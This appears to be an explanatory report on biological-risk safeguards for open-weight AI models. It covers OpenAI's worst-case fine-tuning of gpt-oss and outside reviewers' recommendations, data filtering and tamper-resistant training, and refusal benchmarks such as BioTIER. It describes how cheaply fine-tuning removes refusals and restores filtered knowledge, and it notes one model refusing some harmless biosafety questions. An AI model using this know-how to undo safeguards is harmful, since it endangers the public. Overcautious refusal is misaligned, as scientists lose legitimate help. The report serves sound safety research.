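OpenAI did not repeat this fine-tuning test for the open-weight models it released in October 2025. These were two versions of gpt-oss trained to sort content according to a written policy, for example to help a website's moderators. In *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), OpenAI said that it had used no additional biological or cybersecurity data, and it concluded that its earlier worst-case estimate "cross applies" to the new models.

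That reasoning is sound but limited. An attacker who wanted a dangerous model could already start from gpt-oss, and training the new versions to sort content probably didn't make them a much better starting point. But the argument relies on the old estimate and so shares all its weaknesses, and it wouldn't apply to a model that OpenAI had trained from scratch or taught more biology.

Meta promised a similar test in its April 2026 framework, but when it announced Muse Spark Open that October, it did not say whether it had run one.

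Z.ai has gone further in principle. The guidelines it wrote with Concordia AI call worst-case tests under adversarial fine-tuning "a necessary step for open-weight release". They also describe how Z.ai released its model GLM-5.3 in stages because of the model's potential for misuse. Vetted security partners tested it first, other users then got access through Z.ai's servers, and Z.ai published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. The guidelines describe those evaluations in general terms, so it's unclear whether they included tests under adversarial fine-tuning.

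Outside researchers have also used this approach. In October 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute published *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models*, for which it fine-tuned specialised protein models to test whether removing hazardous training data would remain effective. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* describes a similar test of an open DNA model by a collaboration that included SecureBio. Such work can correct a developer's mistaken confidence, but if it comes after the release, it can't influence the decision to publish the model.

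OpenAI still uses parts of this method to test its hosted models. When SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its launch in November 2026, OpenAI provided a version without biological safeguards, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (October 2026) includes protocol debugging and TroubleshootingBench among its tests. Testing a model without its safeguards shows what it already knows, but not what a user with the weights could teach it. That limitation matters much less for hosted models, because users never get the weights.

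Models have since become much more capable than those in the 2025 study. In April 2026, SecureBio found that a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 exceeded all the expert scores on its question-based tests. A developer that now compared an open-weight model with o3, or with those experts, would learn little about whether it was safe to publish. Wallace and colleagues had warned that if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open models might reach High. Safe releases, they wrote, would then require ways to stop users from training a model for certain tasks, as well as better public defences against biological threats.

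## Which of the reviewers' recommendations on gpt-oss did OpenAI adopt?

Before running its worst-case experiments on gpt-oss, OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to criticise its method. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI reports that it acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers marked as highly urgent. METR's main disagreement is over a request for clear criteria for High capability, which OpenAI counts as met but METR considers only partly met.

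### What the reviewers saw and what OpenAI asked them

The reviewers were METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, a computer scientist who has co-written studies of AI agents that exploit software flaws. OpenAI gave them an early draft of its paper and unpublished details of its training data and test set-up, and held a one-hour question session with the paper's authors. The draft had no results for gpt-oss. According to METR, the draft's preliminary results came from o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model, and the reviewers could also read transcripts of that model's tests. OpenAI ran the gpt-oss experiments after receiving the recommendations.

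The review was well timed. In *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which OpenAI belongs, calls this kind of exercise a methodology review and considers it most valuable early on, while the developer can still change the design. But reviewers who only study a design can't catch mistakes that appear when someone runs the tests. SecureBio's separate tests of the altered gpt-oss filled part of that gap.

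OpenAI later explained, in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), why it had not asked outsiders to repeat the experiment. It argued that few organisations outside the major AI developers have the equipment and expertise for fine-tuning on this scale. That is plausible, given the large computing budget the study assumed.

METR describes the scope of its review as "intentionally narrow". Recommendations had to be relevant to catastrophic risk and either help draw out the model's dangerous capabilities or add to the tests. OpenAI also had to be able to carry them out within 14 business days, using data it could obtain. An earlier version of the guidelines had also invited proposals for safeguards. OpenAI did not ask METR whether to release the weights, and METR did not assess this. OpenAI asked whether its reasons for the High threshold were clear, but not whether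 they were valid.

### What OpenAI changed

The most important changes were to the protocol debugging test, which mattered most to the verdict. METR asked for further checks and reports that an earlier version of the test had overestimated performance. OpenAI fixed the problem and retested all the models.

The review also led OpenAI to add training in debugging and create TroubleshootingBench. Some of the changes favoured release, such as correcting an inflated test, which makes a model look safer. But extra training in the skill a test measures tends to make the model look more dangerous.

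The table shows how METR judged OpenAI's response to its six urgent recommendations.

| METR's recommendation | What OpenAI did, according to METR | METR's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Check the protocol debugging test more thoroughly | Fixed a version that overestimated performance and reran all models | Implemented |
| Fine-tune on material closer to that test | Added training material on debugging | Implemented |
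| Plot how biology and cybersecurity scores change with more computing per question | Published this for one evaluation | Implemented |
| Clarify the computing power, skill and data that low-resource attackers would have | Described the assumed attacker in its paper | Implemented |
| Report refusals before and after fine-tuning, and separate them from lack of ability | Published results for a copy without refusals and described how it made the copy | Implemented |
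| State and justify the criteria for High capability, and explain the role of the debugging test | Explained why it used the test, but published no clear criteria | Partly addressed |

METR graded OpenAI's response generously in places. It had asked about low-resource attackers, but Wallace and colleagues describe a skilled, well-funded one. In its summary, OpenAI says it clarified its assumptions about low-resource attackers and left cost estimates for later. Readers still can't tell from the paper how much someone with a few thousand dollars could achieve.

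OpenAI made several smaller changes to its reports, such as explaining what each test was meant to show. It also replaced an outdated virology test. In its cybersecurity testing, it tried letting the model generate several possible next steps and choose the best. OpenAI also counts clearer expert baselines among the recommendations it adopted, although its paper and model card still differ on the baseline for protocol debugging.

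### The urgent recommendations OpenAI declined

OpenAI gave reasons for turning down three urgent recommendations. It did not say who made them, and none is on METR's list of urgent items.

One recommendation was to let the model make several attempts at every test and use the best. OpenAI declined to do this for all the tests, replying that it had already tried it in part and expected little from repeating them all. Its cybersecurity results support that expectation, since none of the extra methods it tried there added more than four percentage points. The evidence in biology is weaker. Taking the model's most common answer did not help, but OpenAI's own researchers, Wallace and colleagues, acknowledge as a possible weakness of the study that other methods, including choosing the best of several answers, might have improved performance.

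Another proposal was to remove protocol debugging from the criteria for High, because the test covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI said that the test provided a unique safety signal, that dropping it would leave a major gap, and that broader changes to its criteria were out of scope for this release.

This was probably the right decision, since an imperfect measure of an important skill is better than none. But it also meant keeping the older test that most favoured OpenAI's conclusion. Without that test, the case that o3 and gpt-oss lacked practical troubleshooting skill would have depended mainly on TroubleshootingBench, which was new and small.

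The third proposal concerned people who use a hosted model and an open-weight one together. A reviewer wanted OpenAI to estimate how much gpt-oss would add if it answered the questions that hosted models refused. OpenAI replied that it would learn little from this comparison because hosted models seldom refused its test questions, most of which were harmless stand-ins for dangerous ones.

OpenAI was right about its tests, but its answer also reveals a limit of the study. OpenAI justified the release largely by arguing that gpt-oss was generally no more capable than o3. A less capable model can still add risk if it helps with particular steps that a better model refuses to help with, and OpenAI's tests could not measure that.

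The other eight recommendations that OpenAI did not adopt were less urgent, and its summary does not describe them. Under the classification used for Meta and DeepSeek, OpenAI adopted 11 recommendations by its own count, declined 3 with reasons and gave no public response to 8. It adopted 9 of the 12 urgent recommendations but only 2 of the other 10.

### Counts that do not match

METR submitted 17 of the recommendations. According to METR's table, OpenAI implemented 8 of them: 5 of 7 on drawing out the model's capabilities, 2 of 6 on additional tests, and 1 of 3 requests for other information. The table lists METR's only safeguard proposal, which was low-priority, as not even partly implemented. But METR also writes that OpenAI had indicated in the model card that it incorporated 9 of the 17. The model card doesn't give separate figures for each reviewer.

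The totals are also inconsistent. If METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations, SecureBio and Kang made the other 5. METR marked 6 of its own as urgent, out of 12 urgent items in all, so the remaining 6 urgent items would have to come from those 5 recommendations. The model card also lists 10 changes as adopted recommendations, although OpenAI counts 11. Neither METR nor OpenAI explains these differences.

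The discrepancies are small, and on either count OpenAI adopted about half of what METR proposed, but they prevent outsiders from finding out what happened to each recommendation. OpenAI could have avoided this by publishing a numbered list of the recommendations, with the reviewer and the decision beside each one, and describing any sensitive ones in general terms.

### The unpublished threshold for High capability

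OpenAI counts the request for criteria as implemented because it clarified the criteria and kept protocol debugging as a required part of the assessment. METR objects that OpenAI has not published which expert baselines a model would have to exceed, or why. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds", which it kept private.

Preregistering a threshold means recording it before seeing the results, so that nobody can move it afterwards to get the answer they want. Outsiders can rely on this only if someone independent can compare the record with the verdict. METR reports that OpenAI did not even explain how it had registered the thresholds.

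Some parts of the method are public. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) measures a model's help to novices against the tools available in 2021. Before release, OpenAI compares test scores with "indicative thresholds", which it sets in advance as signs that a model may have reached High. The Safety Advisory Group then considers the scores together with other evidence, such as how reliable the tests are. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary, points out that the framework does not discuss the details of the tests.

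The model card gives an indicative threshold for TroubleshootingBench, equal to the human baseline, but doesn't explain how OpenAI combines this with the other results to decide whether a model counts as High. A model might have to pass every test, most of them, or only certain ones. This matters a great deal for gpt-oss because the altered model did well on some biology tests and poorly on others.

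There is a good argument for letting developers use their judgement to discount a test they find to be faulty. A rigid rule would have relied on inflated scores from the early version of the protocol debugging test. But a company that wants to release a model could use the same freedom to discount an inconvenient result, and outsiders could not easily tell the difference.

METR's suggestions would limit this risk while allowing some flexibility. Ideally, it says, a developer would publish its thresholds and not revise them for each new model. METR recognises that this is difficult when the developer adds new tests, so it proposes that the developer instead update the thresholds regularly and share them with the public or outside reviewers before running the tests. OpenAI could show them only to reviewers if it had reason to keep the figures private.

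OpenAI has since written its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet Californian and European rules. The framework's middle tier for biological and chemical risk is defined much like High. The framework again refers to performance levels set in advance without giving the figures.

### What METR could publish

A nondisclosure agreement required METR to submit its account to OpenAI for review and approval. METR published the account on 23 October 2025, eleven weeks after the release of gpt-oss. It says that the review did not change its conclusions, but that it made one material edit at OpenAI's request. METR removed a mention of differences between the early draft of OpenAI's paper and the published version, because OpenAI considers its drafts confidential.

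The deleted reference came from METR's discussion of the High criteria, the only urgent item that METR considered unfinished. Because METR disclosed the edit, readers know that the two versions differed in some way relevant to that discussion, but they don't know how.

OpenAI's agreements with other outside assessors contain similar terms. Excerpts published by OpenAI show that assessors must get written approval before publishing their work. The company says it checks their work for confidential information and factual accuracy. It offers to pay all its assessors, though some decline, and says that payment never depends on their findings.

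In the gpt-oss review, outsiders made suggestions and OpenAI decided which to follow. SecureBio's current rules give it more control as an assessor. It decides its own methods, controls the interpretation of its results and publishes its own report or statement where public disclosure is appropriate. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, on a later OpenAI model, says that OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance from the model but SecureBio kept control of the method.

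### What the adoption rate can show

The 50 percent adoption rate is hard to interpret because OpenAI decided which recommendations were eligible. The 14-day rule probably excluded a proper study of whether gpt-oss helped novices, and almost certainly excluded one in a laboratory, although the Preparedness Framework includes laboratory studies among the evidence that OpenAI may gather for a closer investigation. The lack of novices was one of the main weaknesses of the gpt-oss study, but a reviewer who followed the guidelines could do little about it.

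A developer could achieve a high adoption rate by inviting only small, easy changes, and a conscientious developer could look unresponsive if its reviewers asked for ambitious ones. The rate also gives every item the same weight. If OpenAI had counted the request for High criteria as unmet, its total would have fallen from 11 to 10, or from 50 to about 45 percent. Declining to add a graph would have lowered the total by the same amount, although the criteria determine what all the scores mean.

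Three of the recommendations OpenAI adopted could have changed the verdict: the corrected debugging test, the extra training and TroubleshootingBench. Their adoption is good evidence that the review made the experiment's results more reliable. It is much weaker evidence that OpenAI drew the right conclusion from those results, because METR could not compare them with the company's thresholds.

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes a methodology review from a holistic review, in which outsiders examine whether the developer's conclusion follows from its evidence. METR's review was narrower than a holistic review. OpenAI could have commissioned a holistic review under its existing framework, which allows the Safety Advisory Group to seek independent opinions on the evidence it receives.

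## Can safeguards be built into the weights themselves?

Developers can build safeguards into a model's weights, but nobody has yet shown one that a skilled user couldn't undo at modest cost. The best-supported method is to remove hazardous material from the training data so the model never learns it. Refusal training is easier to reverse, and methods designed to resist later changes have mostly failed when other researchers tested them.

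### Why refusals are easy to reverse

Refusal training comes late in a model's development, after the weights already reflect whatever biology the training text contained. It teaches the model when to withhold an answer but leaves most of the underlying knowledge in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier researchers who described the effect of such training as a "wrapper" around a model's abilities. Further training can remove the wrapper and quickly restore those abilities.

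*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 21 open-weight models kept refusing many kinds of harmful requests after nine types of tampering. It scored answers from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more harmful answers. It counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90 percent of its score on a general knowledge test, since a model that has lost its abilities is of little use to an attacker. Every model scored above 0.74 for harmfulness under at least one attack, including five that researchers had trained to be harder to misuse.

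Those models had at most 8 billion weights, but smaller experiments on models with 32 billion and 70 billion gave similar results. Harmless fine-tuning also raised the scores, though by less.

### What happened when researchers removed the material first

Filtering the training data is meant to keep a model from learning a subject, so that an attacker would have to teach it that subject, which takes suitable data as well as computing time. O'Brien's team, from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI and Britain's AI Security Institute, tested this approach by training several language models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The models differed only in whether and how the researchers had filtered their data.

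The filter looked for terms associated with sensitive areas of biology. The strict version removed every document that contained at least two of these terms, or 8 to 9 percent of all documents. In a milder version, a second program checked the flagged documents for the last phase of training and kept those it classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power used for training.

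O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on a public set of multiple-choice questions, a harmless stand-in for knowledge about biological weapons, leaving out questions that a model could answer by guesswork. When the models couldn't see the answer options side by side, the filtered models did no better than chance.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the kind of material they had filtered out. The protection held up well throughout this fine-tuning, which ran for 10,000 steps (rounds of adjustment to the weights) and about 300 million tokens. The best safeguards added after training lasted less than a tenth as long. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia articles also quickly undid the safeguards added after training, but it left the filtered models' hazardous knowledge unchanged. A hospital or company that adapts a filtered model for its own work is therefore unlikely to weaken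 the protection by accident.

Filtering did not measurably reduce the models' general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension.

#### When the information is in the prompt

A filtered model can still use hazardous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the relevant summary was in the prompt. A model that can search the web might therefore recover much of the information that was filtered out of its training data.

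The researchers note that a person who can find the right paper could also read it without the model. That limits how much the model helps, but a novice may not know which paper to look for or how to understand it. Human experts search more effectively than novices, and Casper and colleagues suggest that models with more expertise may also search more effectively than those with less. If so, a filtered model would be at a disadvantage even with web access. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

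O'Brien's team also added a second safeguard, circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful topics. It stopped the filtered models from using the supplied summaries. No combination of safeguards worked when the researchers both retrained the model and supplied the information.

#### How much protection this gives

Ten thousand steps is a large improvement on earlier safeguards, but O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that it is still a small obstacle. Anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run several thousand. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one such run would cost about $50 in computing time.

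O'Brien and colleagues think data may be the greater obstacle. The material they used for fine-tuning came from a project that spent more than $200,000 on its data and tests, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. But nobody has established how much of it an attacker would need, or how good it would have to be.

The models in the experiment also had little dangerous knowledge to lose. When the team stopped training, the unfiltered model scored about 50 percent on the full set of questions, not much more than the 46 percent that comes from always choosing the longest answer. Leaving out the easily guessed questions made the comparison fairer, but it is still uncertain how well the result applies to a model as capable as gpt-oss.

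Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, re-examined the *Deep Ignorance* models and concluded that filtering may add little or no tamper resistance, because the apparent advantage could disappear without any change in what the models knew at release. Their experiment lasted only a few hundred steps, so it doesn't show what would happen over 10,000. They also don't dispute that the filtered models knew less to begin with, but their findings weaken the claim that ignorance alone makes a model slow to learn.

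### Why filtering seemed to do so little for gpt-oss

OpenAI also filtered the training data for gpt-oss, especially for hazardous biosecurity knowledge. It reused filters from GPT-4o and cut several biology-related datasets to about half their usual size. Wallace and colleagues then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability for which OpenAI had not made those cuts. They trained both models not to refuse, so the scores would reflect what the models could do.

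In biology, gpt-oss scored about the same as o4-mini, which suggests that removing biology data from its training had made little difference. Wallace and colleagues concluded that filtering had produced no "easy wins", but they also saw a possible benefit, since attackers might not gain much by putting the data back.

That is plausible for the ordinary biology text that OpenAI cut by half. It is less convincing for the hazardous documents that the filters removed, because the researchers thought restoring them might make the model more capable.

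OpenAI's approach was much milder than the one in *Deep Ignorance*, which could explain why the results seem to contradict each other. If a fact appears in a hundred documents, halving the data still leaves about fifty, which may be enough for a large model to learn it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove an entire subject and accepted the loss of many harmless documents.

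OpenAI's comparison also tested the cuts more than the filters. Because o4-mini came after GPT-4o, its training data quite possibly passed through the same filters. If so, the comparison couldn't show whether the filters had worked. And o4-mini and gpt-oss may differ in many other ways, while O'Brien's models differed only in their data.

The tests also measured different things. O'Brien's questions mainly tested factual knowledge, while several of OpenAI's required models to work out what had gone wrong in an experiment. A model trained extensively to reason might do that using general knowledge of biology, which no developer would want to filter out. The larger gpt-oss model is also about 17 times the size of O'Brien's models. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether larger models, which learn more from each document, need more extensive filtering.

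Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering can work but depends on how the developer does it. Casper and O'Brien also led the *Deep Ignorance* study, so this is not an independent assessment of it. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise finds that filtering seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because specialised facts come from a small share of documents, whereas a model can pick up a tendency such as rudeness, or a willingness to help with anything, almost anywhere in the training data.

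### Models that learn from DNA and proteins

Some biological models learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Evo 2, for example, is trained on DNA and predicts how a sequence is likely to continue. Scientists use such models to study the effects of mutations or to design new proteins. The concern is that these models might help a specialist design something new, whereas the concern about chatbots is mostly that they could give a novice advice.

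Biological models need different safeguards from chatbots. Refusal training makes little sense for a model that doesn't hold conversations, since a request is just a sequence and carries no sign of the user's purpose. Developers of these models have mostly relied on data filtering. Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, and ESM3-open's developers left out a large set of viral proteins. These models are usually open-weight and smaller than leading chatbots, so they are cheaper to modify. Much of the missing data is publicly available, so getting hold of it would not slow an attacker down as O'Brien and colleagues had hoped.

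*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) introduced BioRiskEval, a set of tests for such models, and applied it to one model, Evo 2. The researchers found that the released model still had some of the abilities the filter was meant to prevent, and that others returned after limited further training. They warned against relying on filtering alone.

The model's abilities were modest. Its predictions about mutations had a correlation of only about 0.2 with measured results, where 1 would be perfect, according to Scale, an AI data company that took part in the research. Scale considers that far too unreliable for malicious use. BioRiskEval therefore provides stronger evidence that this safeguard is weak than that Evo 2 is dangerous.

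BioRiskEval couldn't show how much Evo 2's filter had achieved because it had no unfiltered copy of the model for comparison. Maiwald and colleagues, who include researchers from the AI Security Institute and SecureBio, addressed this by training protein models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without viral data. Filtering made the models worse at tasks involving viral proteins and barely changed their performance on other proteins.

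The effect of filtering grew with model size. Predictions about mutations improved from the smallest model to the largest, but on viral proteins, filtered models improved only about 36 percent as much as unfiltered ones, compared with 99 percent on other proteins.

Further training restored nearly all the lost performance, and the computing cost less than $80 even for the largest model. The cost rose with model size, so filtering might become a serious obstacle in much larger models, but nobody has tested this. The researchers trained only one model of each kind, and they measured skill with viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm.

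One of their findings supports data controls like those Crook and Pannu proposed. When the researchers removed only some virus families, the models did not readily fill the gap by learning from the others. A filter may therefore stay effective longer if an attacker can't get the missing data. This could help with new and sensitive data, but much less with sequences that are already public.

### Can training make a model resist later changes?

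Tamper-resistant training is meant to prepare a model for harmful fine-tuning. Some methods try to make such fine-tuning ineffective, often by simulating it during training and adjusting the weights until the simulated attacks fail. Others try to link harmful abilities to useful ones, so that an attacker who restores the harmful abilities also damages the useful ones.

In August 2024, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues introduced a prominent early method, TAR, in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They used it to restrict knowledge about weapons and to make refusals last longer. They described it as the first method to be robust under their demanding tests, and as evidence that progress was possible.

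Other researchers soon found that TAR was much more fragile than this suggested. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) describes how a second team repeated the tests with minor changes, such as a different random seed, and overturned the original conclusions about TAR and another method. Casper and colleagues found the same pattern across the field. Inventors of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but in tests by other people, the best defences withstand only several hundred steps.

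TAR also made models less useful. Hossain and colleagues tested a version of Llama 3 that TAR's inventors had published. Its worst harmfulness score was 0.12 lower than the ordinary model's, but even before any attack, it scored only about 18 percent on a test of general knowledge, compared with about 45 percent for the ordinary model. Most of that loss came from wrong answers, though some came from answers in the wrong format.

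Zloczower and colleagues surveyed fifteen methods, most of them published since 2025, and tested six. They applied each to four open-weight models and attacked every combination at three intensities, for a total of 72 runs. In all 72, the model was more harmful after the attack than at release. Harmfulness rose by an average of 0.37 on the same 0-to-1 scale that Hossain's team used.

One method was a partial exception, keeping harmfulness low throughout on one of the four models. In some other runs the attack succeeded only by damaging the model's general abilities, which several of these defences are partly meant to cause. These experiments covered harmful requests in general, so they are better evidence about refusals than about biological knowledge.

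The researchers trace the failures to the order of events. Before release, a developer has to guess how long an attacker will train the model and choose a defence based on that guess. The attacker can then train for longer. A method that withstands a fixed amount of training may therefore only delay an attack.

#### Combining the two ideas

The newest method, *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), adds resistance during a model's initial training. The researchers filtered medical text out of the training data, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. At regular intervals during training, they also adjusted the weights to make the model worse at predicting some of the removed text.

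The researchers then measured how much medical text each model had to be trained on to match an unfiltered one. DETER increased the amount to more than 20 times what filtering alone required for their largest model, which has about 1 billion weights, and to about three times for their smallest. This is encouraging because developers of large models need a defence that strengthens with size.

The absolute amounts were small. The largest model needed about 2.1 million tokens of medical text to catch up, roughly the length of twenty novels and about 0.01% of its original training data. Leading open-weight models are more than a hundred times larger, and the trend may not hold at that size.

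Filtering alone failed after only about 100,000 tokens in this experiment, whereas O'Brien and colleagues reported resistance to 300 million. The two teams used different subjects, model sizes and measures. Glarou and Jaggi tracked how well a model predicted medical text, while O'Brien's team asked it questions. A model may learn the style and vocabulary of a subject long before it can answer questions about it. A developer that advertises a number of steps or tokens therefore has to explain what the model could and couldn't do at that point.

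### What filtering costs legitimate biologists

O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering did not harm the model's general abilities, but their general tests left out virology and medical genetics because those subjects overlapped too much with the hazardous material. The finding is therefore less reassuring for virologists than for most other users, since people in those fields are the most likely to miss the removed knowledge. The strict filter also discarded harmless papers that happened to contain words it screened for.

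The loss is easier to see in protein models. In Maiwald and colleagues' largest model, filtering lowered the average correlation between the predicted and measured effects of mutations in viral proteins by 0.12. Those predictions could help someone make a virus more dangerous, but they could also help vaccine researchers anticipate how a virus will change.

DETER has a similar side effect. On the researchers' measure, their largest model's error rose by 4.09 points in medicine, the target subject, and by 0.59 in biology, the most closely related one. With filtering alone, it rose by 1.27 and 0.44. If the target were a branch of biology instead, the model might also get worse at neighbouring branches.

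More precise filters could reduce the damage. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that unwanted passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents, so they remove only those words or passages and keep the rest. Another approach confines hazardous knowledge to a small part of the model during training, so that the developer can remove that part before publishing the model. The developer could then offer the complete version only to trusted scientists, which resembles SecureBio's advice to answer some questions only for verified users.

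Biologists can also restore the knowledge they need by fine-tuning a filtered model on their own data. This is an advantage of open weights, but if a virology laboratory can easily reverse a safeguard this way, so can an attacker with similar skills.

### Which developers use these methods

Refusal training is standard, and all three developers compared here have used it. Data filtering is also common, at least in a basic form. Rathi and Radford report that most leading AI companies do some of it, and Maiwald and colleagues list Llama 3 and Google's open-weight Gemma 3 among the models whose developers filter training data. It is unclear from the public record whether DeepSeek removed hazardous biology from R1's training data.

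However, "filtering" can mean many things. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a language model, describes removing personal information and adult content, and leaves filters for specific harms to future work. Removing that material may be worthwhile, but it wouldn't keep a model from learning dangerous biology.

OpenAI has disclosed more than most developers, explaining what its filters were for and roughly how much biology data it cut. In August 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful content, but none had explained exactly what they removed, how much, or how they checked the results. Without those details, outsiders can't tell whether a company has removed a whole subject or only part of it.

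None of the three developers appears to have used tamper-resistant training of the kind Zloczower and colleagues studied, and OpenAI's researchers treated it as future work. That is hard to criticise, given how poorly these methods have performed in outside tests. Strict data filtering has better evidence behind it, and O'Brien's team needed very little computing power for it. But a developer has to decide on it before training begins, months before anyone can test the finished model's knowledge.

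## How do open-weight models compare in outside tests of biological safeguards?

Open-weight models refuse hazardous biological questions much less often than the most cautious hosted models. When SecureBio tested 52 models in 2026, even the best open-weight one refused fewer than half of the questions it should have refused. US government testers found that Chinese open-weight models answered sensitive biological questions far more often than leading American hosted ones. Both tests used open-weight models as their developers released them, so the results depend on refusal training that anyone can undo in their own copy.

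### What BioTIER measures

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes SecureBio's test of 542 questions, written by 15 specialists with PhDs. The refuse set has 398 questions that a model should not answer for the general public. Of these, 249 concern the most dangerous knowledge, and 149 concern a middle category that SecureBio would make available only to verified scientists. The permit set has 144 harmless questions, many of them written to touch on alarming subjects.

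A model needs good scores on both sets, because one that refused everything would get a perfect score on the first and zero on the second.

The researchers asked each model every question ten times, each time in a single message and without tools. Three other AI models voted on whether each reply contained what the user had asked for. Partial answers and answers with warnings counted as answers. Vague general information counted as a refusal, as did a block by a filter on the company's servers. If a model gave no reply but its written reasoning was readable, the researchers graded the reasoning instead.

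The score therefore measures whether a model answers, not whether the answer was correct or would help anyone do harm. Marshall and colleagues also did not test conversations in other languages, longer exchanges or deliberate attempts to get around refusals.

### How the 52 models scored

The refusal rates ranged from 5.6 percent for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4 percent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The table lists a selection of the rates.

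| Model | Developer | How people get it | Hazardous questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | Hosted | 96.4% |
| Grok 4.20 (first run) | xAI | Hosted | 80.2% |
| o4-mini | OpenAI | Hosted | 72.4% |
| GPT-5.5 (first run) | OpenAI | Hosted | 67.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | Open-weight | 47.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (first run) | Google | Hosted | 45.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | OpenAI | Open-weight | 37.1% |
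| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | Open-weight | 33.4% |
| Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Llama 3.3 70B | Moonshot, DeepSeek, Meta | Open-weight | Below 30% |
| Large 3, Medium 3.1, Medium 3.5 | Mistral | Mixed | 9.1–10.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | DeepSeek | Open-weight | 5.6% |

A hosted model may still refuse few hazardous questions. Google's Gemini 2.5 models refused only about 9 to 12 percent of them, and OpenAI's GPT-4 series refused 11 to 26 percent. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused 28.1 percent, less than GLM-5.2. The models that scored high are a fairly small group of recent hosted models whose developers have worked on this problem.

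A developer's nationality is also a poor guide to how often its models refuse. Meta's Llama 3.3 and the three models from Mistral, a French company, all refused less than GLM-5.2. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models did best among the open-weight ones, but the larger was only about 14 points ahead of GLM-5.2.

OpenAI's researchers had judged the company's o4-mini and gpt-oss models to be similar in general ability, but o4-mini's refusal rate on the hazardous questions was 25 percentage points higher. Some of that difference may come from filters on OpenAI's servers, which gpt-oss does not have.

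None of the open-weight models that Marshall and colleagues list came close to the 80 percent standard that Meta's April 2026 framework suggests for models above moderate risk. But that standard is meant for models with dangerous capabilities, which some of the older models may not have had.

#### Refusing more without blocking scientists

Most models answered more than 98 percent of the harmless questions. The main exceptions were Anthropic's most heavily protected models, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3 percent. It mostly refused questions close to the boundary, such as general ones about biosafety, so a biologist in an unrelated field would probably notice little difference.

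Results for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro suggest that a developer can increase refusals without much loss of performance on harmless questions. When Marshall and colleagues tested Gemini a second time on 2 July, its refusal rate had risen from 45.5 to 73.5 percent, while its score on the harmless questions barely changed. Nearly all of the refusals in the second run came from a filter outside the model, compared with none in the first.

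This is less encouraging for open-weight models, whose developers would need to get a similar result without a filter.

Safeguards on hosted models can also get weaker. Over the same period, GPT-5.5's refusal rate fell from 67.2 to 52.3 percent and Grok 4.20's from 80.2 to 68.0 percent, while Claude Opus 4.8's stayed at about 95 percent. A hosted model's score can therefore change after a test, whereas a downloaded copy's score should stay the same unless its user changes the model.

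#### Gaps that an average can hide

DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 hazardous questions. Adding five more models raised the total to only 388, so a person looking for answers would have gained little by trying several. Every model reliably refused the other ten.

A high overall score can also hide a serious gap. Most of the models answered every question on one hazardous theme, which Marshall and colleagues leave unnamed for safety reasons. Questions on that theme made up more than 40 percent of the hazardous questions that the four most cautious Claude models answered.

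Developers can request BioTIER's questions for their own testing and might then train their models to pass. SecureBio withholds some questions to detect this. Several AI companies helped pay for BioTIER's development, though according to the paper, no funder had a role in its design or analysis.

### What CAISI found in GLM-5.2

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing center, uses a private set of sensitive biological questions. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compared the Chinese open-weight model with two others, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6, and with hosted American models from OpenAI and Anthropic. CAISI completed the assessment on 8 July, three weeks after Z.ai published the weights.

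GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions less often than the other Chinese models, but much more often than the American ones. Its answers also contained more relevant detail than the American models' did. Z.ai had reported no results of its own from tests of the model's safeguards.

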